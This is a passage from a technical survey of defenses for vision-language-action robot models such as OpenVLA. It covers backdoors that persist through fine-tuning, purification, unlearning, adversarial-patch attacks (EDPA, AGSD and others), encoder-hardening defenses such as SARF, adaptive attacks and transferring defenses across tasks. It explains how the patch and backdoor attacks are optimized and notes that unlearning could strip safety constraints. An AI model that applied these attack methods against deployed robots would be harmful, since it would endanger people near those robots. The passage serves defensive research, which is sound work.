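Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured how large this side effect is. They planted backdoors in OpenVLA and then fine-tuned it on clean LIBERO demonstrations, as a user would. They score an attack as

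$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{S^{\text{atk}}_{\text{trig}}}{S^{\text{clean}}_{\text{trig}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S^{\text{atk}}_{\text{no}}}{S^{\text{clean}}_{\text{no}}}$$

with a cap at 100%. Each $S$ is a task success rate. The superscript gives the model, attacked or clean, and the subscript shows whether the trigger was present. The score is high if the trigger ruins the attacked model's performance and its performance is otherwise normal.

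After clean fine-tuning, three earlier attacks scored 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7% on average, while an attack that Zhou and colleagues designed to persist still scored 95.3%. On the Object suite, the attacked model completed 98.0% of tasks without the trigger and none with it. In simulation, resetting a fifth of the model's modules, a crude repair, only lowered the attack's score to 90.4%. On a real arm, the attack scored 79.8% after fine-tuning.

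The five-demonstration backdoor also survived. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data and measured how often it still completed the attacker's task:

| Clean fine-tuning | Attacker's task, trigger present | Original task, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

The extra 4,000 steps weakened the attack by four points and lowered clean performance by about as much. Huang and colleagues suspect that the attack weakened partly because the robot had become worse at manipulation. Much longer fine-tuning might do more, since 5,000 steps is a tenth of what they used to train the GoBA model. But a user who doesn't know which attack they face can't tell whether fine-tuning has removed it, even if clean performance is good afterward.

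### Retraining a model on its own good behavior

*TMT* proposes a more direct repair, which it calls purification. A backdoored model acts correctly when the trigger is absent, because the attacker wanted it to pass tests. Those correct actions can serve as training targets for scenes that contain the trigger.

The procedure starts with two copies of the backdoored model, a frozen teacher and a student that will be repaired. Engineers set up the same scene twice, once with the trigger and once without. The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger and chooses an action chunk. The robot carries out that chunk in both scenes, so the scenes stay synchronized, and the engineers record both camera views. They repeat this until the task ends.

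The student then trains on the pairs. Let $o$ be the view without the trigger, $\tilde{o}$ the view with it, and $u$ the instruction. The teacher is $\pi$ and the student is $\pi_\psi$:

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(o,u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o},u) - \pi(o,u)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term preserves the student's normal behavior, and the second trains it to act as though the trigger were absent. The method does not require a clean reference model, which a user would rarely have.

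*TMT* tested this on LIBERO-10, another name for the Long suite. The table shows how often the robot completed its original task.

| Attack | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 95.5% |

After purification, the trigger made almost no difference, and the largest loss in clean performance was 2.2 points. *TMT* calls these results preliminary. They are far better than any result from clean fine-tuning in the tests above, although the attacks and task suites differ.

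The main difficulty is that engineers need the trigger to record the second scene. In these experiments they knew it because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A user who only suspects a backdoor would not know which object to place in the scene. A detector on a running robot might reveal a suspicious object that engineers could then use for purification, but *TMT* does not test the two steps together. The recorded pairs would also not address a second backdoor with a different trigger. Matching two scenes step by step is much easier in a simulator than on a real table.

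### Unlearning selected behavior

Sometimes engineers have recordings of the behavior that they want to remove. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, use such recordings to make a trained model unlearn it. They divide the data into a forget set, which shows the unwanted behavior, a retain set of behavior to keep, and a boundary set of similar scenes or instructions that must still work. Training then minimizes

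$$L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}}L_{\text{feat}} - \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

where the $\lambda$ values are weights. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the prediction error on the retain set, plus a penalty for departing from the original model there. $L_{\text{feat}}$ penalizes changes to the model's internal image features on the retain and boundary sets. The last two terms have minus signs, so training makes them larger. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on the forget set, and $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ measures how far the new outputs on that set have moved from the old ones.

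The work proceeds in three stages. VLA-Forget first changes the visual encoder, to weaken the model's response to the visual cue. It then changes the projector, where the cue becomes linked to the language model's representations, and finally the upper layers of the language backbone, which produce the action tokens. In the backbone, it chooses layers by the ratio

$$\text{Sig}(l) = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{retain}}\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

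where $\theta_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high for a layer that strongly affects the unwanted behavior and hardly affects the rest. If the behavior persists, the method adds the next layer and continues. All changes are LoRA corrections, so engineers can undo them.

Ranjan and Polyzou tested which parts of OpenVLA they needed to change, using data from Open X-Embodiment:

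| Parts changed | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 65% | 12% |
| Projector only | 75% | 15% |
| Language backbone only | 74% | 8% |
| Projector and backbone | 77% | 6% |
| All three | 78% | 5% |
| All three, without the terms that protect other behavior | 64% | 4% |

They conclude that unwanted behavior is spread over all three parts. The evidence for including the encoder is thin, because including it improved each figure by only one point, and results typically varied by one to three points between runs. The protective terms clearly matter, since simple gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the forget set, also reached 5% violations but had just 40% task success. Compressing the repaired model's weights to 4 bits, as engineers might do to fit it on a robot's computer, brought back part of the unwanted behavior and raised violations from 5% to 8%.

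It is unclear how well this would work against a backdoor, because the main experiments remove unsafe or mistaken responses, not a deliberately planted backdoor. In one of the two benchmarks, the forget set made up 30% of the data, whereas an attacker may need to poison only 1%. The objective also pushes the model away from the recorded action without specifying a replacement, so the robot could replace one harmful action with another. Purification avoids this because the teacher supplies the correct action.

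Engineers who have found the poisoned recordings can do something simpler than unlearning: delete them and fine-tune again from a model that never saw them. This removes the recordings' influence completely, and it is practical for 500 demonstrations and a LoRA correction. Unlearning is more attractive when the poison was in the pretraining data, since few users have the compute to repeat OpenVLA's pretraining. Ranjan and Polyzou do not guarantee complete removal, and they warn that somebody could use the same technique to remove a model's safety constraints.

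## Adversarial fine-tuning of the visual encoder

Clean training data does not protect a robot from an adversarial patch. Engineers can teach the model to act correctly despite patches by adding them to the training images. Researchers call this adversarial training, or adversarial fine-tuning when it starts from a model that is already trained.

### Training against the worst patch

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on recorded images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of those images that an attacker could produce. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, a study of vision-language models, write the objective as

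$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct output and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change so small that a person would hardly notice it. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximize the loss, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the resulting loss. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so training takes a few gradient steps on the image to raise the loss, then one step on the weights to lower it.

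A patch attacker faces a different limit. The pixels can take any color, but only within a small area. Xu and colleagues write the patched image as

$$v \oplus \delta = (1-p)\odot v + p \odot \delta$$

where $v$ is the camera image and $p$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Their patches measure 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the picture. The attacker also has to print a single patch that works on every image the camera will take. With the behavior cloning loss, the objective for a VLA model would therefore be

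$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(v,l,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid v\oplus\delta,\ l)\big]$$

where $l$ is the instruction and $a$ is the demonstrator's action. The average is inside the maximum because the attacker chooses one $\delta$ for the whole dataset.

### Why defenders retrain only the encoder

The defenses in this section retrain only the visual encoder, using a loss on its output rather than on the robot's actions.

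One reason is the amount of compute required. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Wang, Xie and colleagues say the additional compute is often five to ten times that of normal training. For OpenVLA, that could turn two weeks of robot training into months. Researchers hardening CLIP, a widely used visual encoder, faced the same problem. Their methods, TeCoA and FARE, fine-tune the already trained encoder on a much smaller set of images.

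Training the whole model can also fail outright. When Wang, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a vision-language model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model stopped working. The same training succeeded when the encoder had already been adversarially trained.

Evidence also suggests that patches cause harm through their effect on the encoder. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares the encoder's features with and without a patch. One attack it studies, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), optimizes a patch to push the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one. Although the attack's objective does not include visual features, the features at the patch's location changed sharply and came to resemble those of a robot arm. An encoder that produced the correct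 features despite the patch should therefore restore much of the robot's behavior.

Retraining the encoder is also convenient because it needs no recorded actions, and the rest of the model can stay as it is if the encoder still produces nearly the same features on clean images. Alternatives such as blurring each image or compressing it as a JPEG before it reaches the model take less compute, but *Detect and Suppress* (2026), a paper on a runtime defense, notes that these give only limited protection against patches.

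### How the EDPA defense works

Xu and colleagues built their defense around their own attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). EDPA optimizes a patch to move the image's embeddings away from their clean values and to change how closely they match the words of the instruction. The attacker needs access to the encoders but not to the language backbone. Patches optimized on the public base version of OpenVLA also raised the failure rates of its fine-tuned versions to between 67% and 92%, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret offers little protection.

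The defense alternates between improving the patch and improving the encoder:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and fill the patch with random pixels.
2. Draw a batch of images with their instructions.
3. Change the patch by one gradient step that increases EDPA's attack loss.
4. Paste the patch into the images and change the encoder $E$ by one step that lowers the defense loss below.
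5. Repeat from step 2, replacing the patch with new random pixels every 1,000 rounds.

Training resets the patch to noise every 1,000 rounds, so the encoder trains against 50 patches over 50,000 rounds. Without the resets, it might learn to ignore just one particular patch. Training also uses the unfinished versions of each patch, which adds variety. An attacker can optimize a single patch for far longer, and Xu and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 steps for theirs. The patches in training are therefore probably less refined than the ones in the tests.

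The defense loss compares the retrained encoder with the frozen one:

$$L = \alpha\,\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta) - E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

The clean term keeps the features of normal images from changing. The patched term pulls the features of a patched image toward those of the same image without the patch. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

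Suppose an encoder described an image with just two numbers. The original encoder gives $(2, 1)$ for the clean image and $(-1, 3)$ for the patched one. At the start of training, $E$ and $E_0$ are the same, so the clean term is zero. The patched term is $(-3)^2 + 2^2 = 13$, and the loss is 6.5. Later, the encoder gives $(1.8, 1.1)$ for the clean image and $(1.4, 1.5)$ for the patched one:

$$L = 0.5\,(0.04 + 0.01) + 0.5\,(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.33$$

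The patched features have moved most of the way back, and the clean features have shifted slightly. Both terms measure distance from the frozen encoder's features to prevent the encoder from collapsing to a constant output. If the loss only measured the distance between patched and clean features, an encoder that output $(0, 0)$ for every image would have zero loss, even though it couldn't tell images apart. Under the actual loss, that encoder scores 5.

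One weakness is that the target includes features of whatever the patch covers. If the patch hides the bowl that the robot should pick up, the method still trains the encoder to produce the features of a visible bowl. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder.

### What the EDPA defense achieves

Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA with its original encoder and with the retrained one. They also used two attacks that the encoder had not been trained on, UADA and the Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA). UPA targets only the three numbers for the arm's position. The table gives failure rates in percent before and after the defense, each from 500 attempts repeated with three random seeds.

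| Suite | Clean | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 100 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 100 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 92.1 → 43.9 |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 100 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 68.3 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 100 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 99.6 → 86.7 |
| Average | 25.3 → 26.8 | 100 → 65.8 | 97.4 → 78.3 | 97.4 → 61.4 |

The defense helps in every attacked case, but the robot still fails about two attempts in three under the attack used in training. It does worst on the Long suite, and the tasks' normal difficulty doesn't fully explain why. Under EDPA, the defended model kept about 74% of its normal success rate on Spatial but only 17% on Long, probably because longer tasks give the remaining errors more chances to cause a failure.

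Unoptimized patches of random noise raised the original model's average failure rate to 46.7%. With the defense, the rate was 27.2%, almost the same as with no patch. The defense therefore works much better against this kind of noise than against patches optimized by an attacker.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimized new test patches against the retrained encoder. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same defense on OpenVLA with EDPA patches optimized against the original model, and got much better results. The defended models' success rates were 60.4% on Goal and 27.6% on Long, compared with the 26.1% and 8.8% implied by the table above. New patches in Xu and colleagues' tests would explain the gap, but so would a difference in how the two groups trained the encoder.

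The defense also works on newer models. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* reports these success rates, in percent, when EDPA patches appear in the camera views:

| Model and suite | No patch, no defense | Patch, no defense | Patch, EDPA defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 | 22.2 | 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 | 49.6 | 89.4 |
| π0, Long | 81.0 | 32.8 | 72.6 |

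These results are far better than those for OpenVLA, although patches re-optimized against the defended model do considerably more damage. The defense needs little adaptation for models that produce action tokens, regression outputs or a flow, because its loss involves only the encoder.

Clean performance appears to drop only slightly, by about one and a half points on average for OpenVLA. But LIBERO's test images closely resemble the images used for retraining, so the benchmark may miss a loss on other kinds of images. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported such a loss with CLIP. The stronger version of FARE lowered accuracy on ImageNet, whose images it had trained on, from 75.5% to 70.8%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 43.9%. Nobody has reported a comparable test for a VLA model with either of the defenses in this section, although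 a robot in a real kitchen will see many unfamiliar images.

### An attack on attention

An attacker can exploit the EDPA defense because it gives feature errors of the same size equal weight, whether they affect the background or determine where the robot looks.

When a model like OpenVLA computes an action, each action token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the image tokens. The weights, called attention, add up to one. If most of the weight goes to an adversarial patch, little is left for the gripper and the object it should grasp. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to cause this, called Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD). It optimizes a patch to draw the action tokens' attention and, like EDPA, to disrupt the image features and their match with the instruction. During optimization, the patch appears at random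 positions, angles and sizes so that it will still work when printed.

AGSD made the original OpenVLA fail in every attempt. With the EDPA defense, the average failure rate was still 96.6%. This may be because attention weights depend exponentially on how well a feature matches the action token's query. A small remaining error in the wrong direction could then receive a large attention weight, even if the squared distance in the defense loss is low.

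### How SARF protects attention

Zhang and colleagues respond with structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF). Like the purification of backdoored models, it trains a student to match a frozen teacher. The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the same image with a patch, but here only the student's visual encoder changes. The loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{SARF}} = 0.5\,L_{\text{feat}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{att}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{geo}}$$

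**Feature anchoring** compares the features of the $N$ image tokens:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_S^{(i)},\, z_T^{(i)}\big)$$

where $z_S^{(i)}$ and $z_T^{(i)}$ are the student's and teacher's features for token $i$. The cosine depends on direction and ignores length. In the earlier example, $(1.4, 1.5)$ has a loss of about 0.06 relative to the target $(2, 1)$. A vector of $(4, 2)$ would have a loss of zero, although the EDPA defense would penalize it.

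**Attention distillation** makes the student's action tokens look where the teacher's do. For each action token, the attention weights over the image form a probability distribution, $P_T$ for the teacher and $P_S$ for the student. SARF minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P_T + P_S)$$

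$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_k P_k \log (P_k/M_k)$ measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the teacher gives 50% of its attention to the gripper, 40% to the bowl and 10% to the spot where the patch is. If an attack changes the student's attention to 10%, 10% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.28, out of a possible 0.69. If training brings the student to 45%, 35% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. The action tokens' attention comes from the language backbone, so each training step has to run the backbone and pass gradients back through it, although its weights stay fixed. SARF therefore saves less computation than a method that uses the encoder alone.

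**Geometric consistency** preserves the relations between important parts of the image. For each pair of image tokens $i$ and $j$, SARF computes the cosine $G_{ij}$ between their features and penalizes differences between the student and the teacher:

$$L_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,(G^S_{ij} - G^T_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} + \epsilon}, \qquad M_{ij} = (m_i\, m_j)^2$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero, and $m_i$ is the highest attention that any word of the instruction gives to token $i$ in the teacher. A pair of tokens with $m$ values of 0.8 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.16, while a pair of background tokens with values of 0.1 each gets 0.0001. The term therefore concentrates almost entirely on what the instruction mentions. Because $m_i$ comes from the clean image, the patch can't influence it.

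The table shows failure rates in percent for OpenVLA with and without an AGSD patch. For the SARF column, Zhang and colleagues optimized a new patch against the defended model.

| Suite | No patch, SARF | AGSD, no defense | AGSD, EDPA defense | AGSD, SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.4 | 100 | 90.2 | 17.0 |
| Object | 11.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 14.2 |
| Goal | 21.0 | 100 | 97.2 | 26.5 |
| Long | 46.6 | 100 | 99.0 | 56.8 |
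| Average | 23.5 | 100 | 96.6 | 28.6 |

On average, a patch made specifically to defeat SARF raises the failure rate by only about five percentage points. That would be an extraordinary result, and it needs confirmation by researchers outside the group that developed SARF. Even ΔCLIP, an encoder that Wang, Xie and colleagues trained adversarially from the start on web-scale data, drops from 74.8% to 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the attack on ΔCLIP changes every pixel slightly, while the patch used against SARF replaces 5% of the image.

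Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the loss and measured failure on the Spatial suite:

| Parts of the loss | Clean | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Without feature anchoring | 31.6% | 34.9% | 37.2% |
| Without attention distillation | 14.2% | 44.6% | 87.5% |
| Without geometric consistency | 14.0% | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Attention distillation only | 34.7% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
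| Geometric consistency only | 37.9% | 59.8% | 81.6% |

Feature anchoring mainly protects clean performance, and attention distillation provides most of the resistance to AGSD. Attention distillation alone is not enough, perhaps because a model can attend to the right image regions and still misinterpret them.

SARF's dependence on attention limits which models it can be used on. Zhang and colleagues applied it only to OpenVLA, where the action tokens' attention to the image is easy to read out. Using it on models that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching would first require finding the equivalent connections.

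### Which patches did SARF train on?

Zhang and colleagues don't state which patches they used to train the student. If they used AGSD patches, the test compares a defense trained against AGSD with one trained only against EDPA.

The best evidence comes from a closely related defense, the attention-protective fine-tuning in *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), which was written by two of SARF's developers. It uses SARF's three terms with the same weights and adds a fourth that compares how the teacher's and student's attention change from one step to the next, because when a model is attacked, its attention tends to stay on the patch. Yin and Zhang generate patches at each training step with an attack called VASA, which uses the same three terms as AGSD, with the same weights, plus one that makes the printed pattern smoother.

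The average failure rate under Yin and Zhang's attack was 25.9% with the fourth term and 28.6% when they removed it. The second figure is the same as SARF's average under AGSD, so SARF looks like the same method without the fourth term and was very probably trained on AGSD patches.

If so, the tests show that an encoder can learn to resist new patches from an attack it was trained against, even when the attacker optimizes them for the defended model. They also show that training against EDPA doesn't carry over to AGSD. They don't show how much of SARF's advantage comes from its loss and how much from its training patches. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train an encoder on AGSD patches with the EDPA defense's loss, and neither SARF's developers nor Yin and Zhang report doing so.

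SARF without attention distillation comes closest to that experiment. It still matches features, presumably on the same patches, but it failed 87.5% of the time under AGSD. This suggests that the training patches alone do not explain SARF's success. However, this version is a poor substitute for the EDPA method, because it failed 44.6% of the time with a random patch, compared with 35.8% for a model with no defense and 19.4% for the EDPA defense.

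Some of the reported numbers are also questionable. The figures of 44.6% and 87.5%, along with several others, appear again in the ablation for *VLAGuard*. SARF reports them for the Spatial suite, but the *VLAGuard* results for the complete method match averages over all four suites. Both sets of measurements would be unlikely to agree to the decimal. *VLAGuard* also reports a failure rate of 99.8% for the EDPA defense under EDPA on the Object suite, where Xu and colleagues measured 58.6%.

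The older attacks UADA and UPA allow a fairer comparison, since training against AGSD would not have included them. SARF's average failure rate was 26.8% under UADA and 26.0% under UPA, so its protection seems to extend beyond the attack used in training. Re-optimized patches would make this evidence stronger, but Zhang and colleagues mention re-optimization only for AGSD.

Under EDPA, SARF averaged 27.4% and the EDPA defense 65.8%. The EDPA defense's averages under the older attacks match those Xu and colleagues published exactly, so they were probably not new measurements. The EDPA defense did better in the later tests in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, which shares several authors with SARF. There, SARF's lead under EDPA shrank from 48.5 points to 14.2 on Goal and from 37.2 to 18.4 on Long. Much of SARF's original lead came from the EDPA defense's weaker results in the earlier tests.

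### Printed patches on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues also printed an AGSD patch and placed it in the workspace of a PiPER robot arm. They ran 100 attempts per task and condition, varying the objects' positions and the camera's angle and distance. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | No patch, no defense | Patch, no defense | Patch, EDPA defense | Patch, SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
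| Pick and place | 79 | 32 | 51 | 74 |
| Open a drawer | 71 | 23 | 42 | 63 |
| Stack | 66 | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| Average | 72.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 65.0 |

With 300 attempts per condition, the 24-point difference between the two defenses is much too large to be chance. The printed patch is weaker than the simulated one, since the undefended robot still succeeded in almost a quarter of its attempts. The EDPA defense, nearly useless against AGSD in simulation, recovered about a third of the lost performance here. Changes in viewpoint and lighting probably weaken the attack.

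These trials were an easier test of SARF than the simulation because every model faced the same printed patch. An attacker who knew about SARF could optimize and print a new one. Zhang and colleagues also don't report SARF's success rate without a patch, so the trials don't show how much the defense affects a real robot's performance when it isn't under attack.

Yin and Zhang ran a larger version with five tasks and 2,000 attempts in total. Under attack, the average success rate was 23.0% without a defense and 67.4% with theirs. The undefended robot succeeded 71.6% of the time when no patch was present. The remaining failures included cases where the arm completely hid the target object from the camera, which no change to the encoder can fix.

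## Adaptive attacks, certification and reuse on new tasks

Researchers often test a defended model with a patch optimized against the original model. An attacker who can obtain the defended weights would optimize a new patch against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this an adaptive attack, which it defines as one constructed after the defense is complete, by someone who knows how the defense works.

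### Why an old patch can overstate a defense

Let $S(\theta,\delta)$ be the success rate of a model with weights $\theta$ when patch $\delta$ is in view. If $\delta_0$ is the patch made for the original model and $\theta^R$ are the defended weights, then

$$S(\theta^R,\delta_0)\ \ge\ \min_{\delta} S(\theta^R,\delta)$$

The left side is the result with the old patch, and the right side is the result against the best possible attacker. The two can differ greatly because a patch exploits details of particular weights, and almost any change to the weights can disturb it.

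This effect can be large even when nobody has tried to defend the model. Xu and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 64.8% on LIBERO when they attacked OpenVLA-OFT with patches optimized for it, but only 29.8% with patches optimized for its base model. Ordinary fine-tuning had made the base model's patches less than half as harmful, although it hadn't made OpenVLA-OFT robust.

Results with old patches are still useful for judging the risk from an attacker who has only a public model, without the victim's fine-tuned weights or data from its task. Wang and colleagues study this kind of attacker. But results with old patches are of little use for judging the risk to a defended model whose weights are public.

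### The EDPA defense against new patches

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues tested the EDPA defense on OpenVLA-OFT with the old patches and, in an adaptive test, with new patches optimized against the defended model. They optimized one new patch for each of the model's two cameras, using the same 50,000 steps as for the old patches, and applied both at once.

On the Goal suite, the defended model's success rate fell from 96.2% under the old patches to 85.4% under the new ones. On the Long suite, it fell from 85.2% to 43.8%. Each figure comes from 500 attempts and has a standard error of about two points or less, so both drops are too large to be due to chance.

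On Long, the undefended model succeeded 93.2% of the time without patches and 10.0% with them. The defense recovers about 90% of that loss when tested with the old patches, but only about 41% with new ones.

An undefended model is much more vulnerable when both cameras are attacked. On Long, its success rate was 68.4% with a patch on only the main camera, 48.2% with a patch on only the wrist camera, and 10.0% with both. If the two effects were independent, the rate with both patches would be about 35%. The model probably uses the clean view to compensate for the attacked one, so testing with only one patched camera can make a two-camera robot look safer than it is.

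Even 43.8% may be too optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues optimized the two patches separately and kept EDPA's loss, whereas an attacker could optimize them together or use another loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated because they have to be tailored to each defense.

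SARF has not yet been tested against such a tailored attack, because Zhang and colleagues kept AGSD's objective when they re-optimized the patch. SARF's loss doesn't protect the attention of the instruction's words, so an attacker could try to redirect it. Xu and colleagues saw EDPA patches do this in an undefended OpenVLA. The SARF paper lists adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends scoring each image against whichever attack works best on it. The VLA studies instead report a separate average for each attack. If two patches cause failures in different scenes, an attacker who picks the more effective patch for each scene will cause a higher failure rate than either patch's average.

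### Moving a defense to another task

The EDPA defense takes 50,000 training steps, and a company would have to repeat them for each of its specialized policies. To avoid this repetition, *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* proposes a method called the Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV), which takes the change that adversarial fine-tuning made to the encoders of some policies and adds it to the encoder of another.

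For each source task $i$, let $\theta_i$ be the encoder's original weights and $\theta_i^R$ its weights after adversarial fine-tuning. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the defended ones: $\Delta_i = \theta_i^R - \theta_i$.
2. Average these updates over the $M$ source tasks: $\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \Delta_i$.
3. Rescale the average so that its length equals the average length of the source updates, $r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert$.
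4. Add the result to the target policy's encoder:

$$\theta_T' = \theta_T + \lambda\,\bar\Delta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

The target policy needs no adversarial images and no further training. However, its encoder must have the same architecture and initial weights as the source encoders. Otherwise, weights in the same position could serve different purposes, and adding them would make no sense.

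Step 3 is needed because averaging shortens updates that point in different directions. Suppose two updates have length $r$ and are orthogonal, such as $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Their average is $(r/2,\, r/2)$, which has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{4}+\frac{r^2}{4}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt2}$$

The scaling factor is therefore $\lambda = r/(r/\sqrt2) = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The plain average contains each source update at half strength, and the rescaled average at about 71%. For two identical updates, the factor would be 1 because averaging wouldn't shorten them.

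In the experiments, the source updates came from the Spatial and Object suites. They were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.094. Their average length was 10.600, but averaging the updates themselves produced one of length 7.841. Dividing the first length by the second gives a factor of 1.352.

The table shows success rates on Goal and Long, which supplied no data for the transferred updates. Patches covered part of both camera views.

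| Suite and method | No patch | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, no defense | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal, Spatial update only | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 |
| Goal, plain average | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 |
| Goal, SN-TRV | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Goal, EDPA defense trained on Goal | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Long, no defense | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long, Spatial update only | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
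| Long, plain average | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Long, SN-TRV | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Long, EDPA defense trained on Long | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

Much of the protection transfers even from a single source task, which suggests that the encoder learns something about patches in general and not only about the images of one task. Under new patches, SN-TRV performs close to a defense trained on the target task. Its 2.8-point lead on Long is small enough to be due to chance.

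The plain average did worse than the Spatial update alone, and rescaling it gained 17 to 20 points under both old and new patches. SN-TRV also had better clean performance than the plain average, which is odd because SN-TRV moves the encoder further from the one the rest of the policy trained with. The difference was two to three points, so it could be partly chance.

Too large an update can reduce both robustness and clean performance. With $\lambda = 2$, which adds the two source updates at full strength, success under old patches fell to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and clean performance fell to 86.4% and 76.8%. Factors of 1.25 and 1.41 came within about five points of SN-TRV on both suites, so the exact value seems to matter little. SN-TRV's rule is useful because it finds a reasonable factor without any tests on the target task.

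Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the half of the encoder's parameter groups where the two source updates agreed most. This version, rescaled to SN-TRV's length, reached 89.4% on Goal and 70.6% on Long under old patches. Those results are 6.0 and 8.8 points below SN-TRV, so the groups with less agreement also seem to contribute.

With SN-TRV, π0's success rate under old patches was 89.8% on Goal and 71.4% on Long, compared with 49.6% and 32.8% without a defense. Clean performance fell more than it did on OpenVLA-OFT. On Long, it dropped from 81.0% to 75.8%, or about two standard errors, while adversarial fine-tuning that included the target suite lowered it only to 78.6%. On OpenVLA, clean performance on Goal fell by 4.8 points. Users should therefore measure clean performance after the transfer, even though the method needs no data from the target task.

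### A transferred defense keeps its blind spots

SN-TRV adds a change that some other training process found, so it can't protect against attacks that this process left uncovered. Zhang and colleagues showed this on OpenVLA by transferring updates from two different defenses. These are the success rates under patches made for the original model:

| Source of the update | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
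|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EDPA defense | 59.2 | 2.0 | 27.4 | 0.8 |
| SARF | 72.4 | 71.8 | 44.0 | 43.2 |

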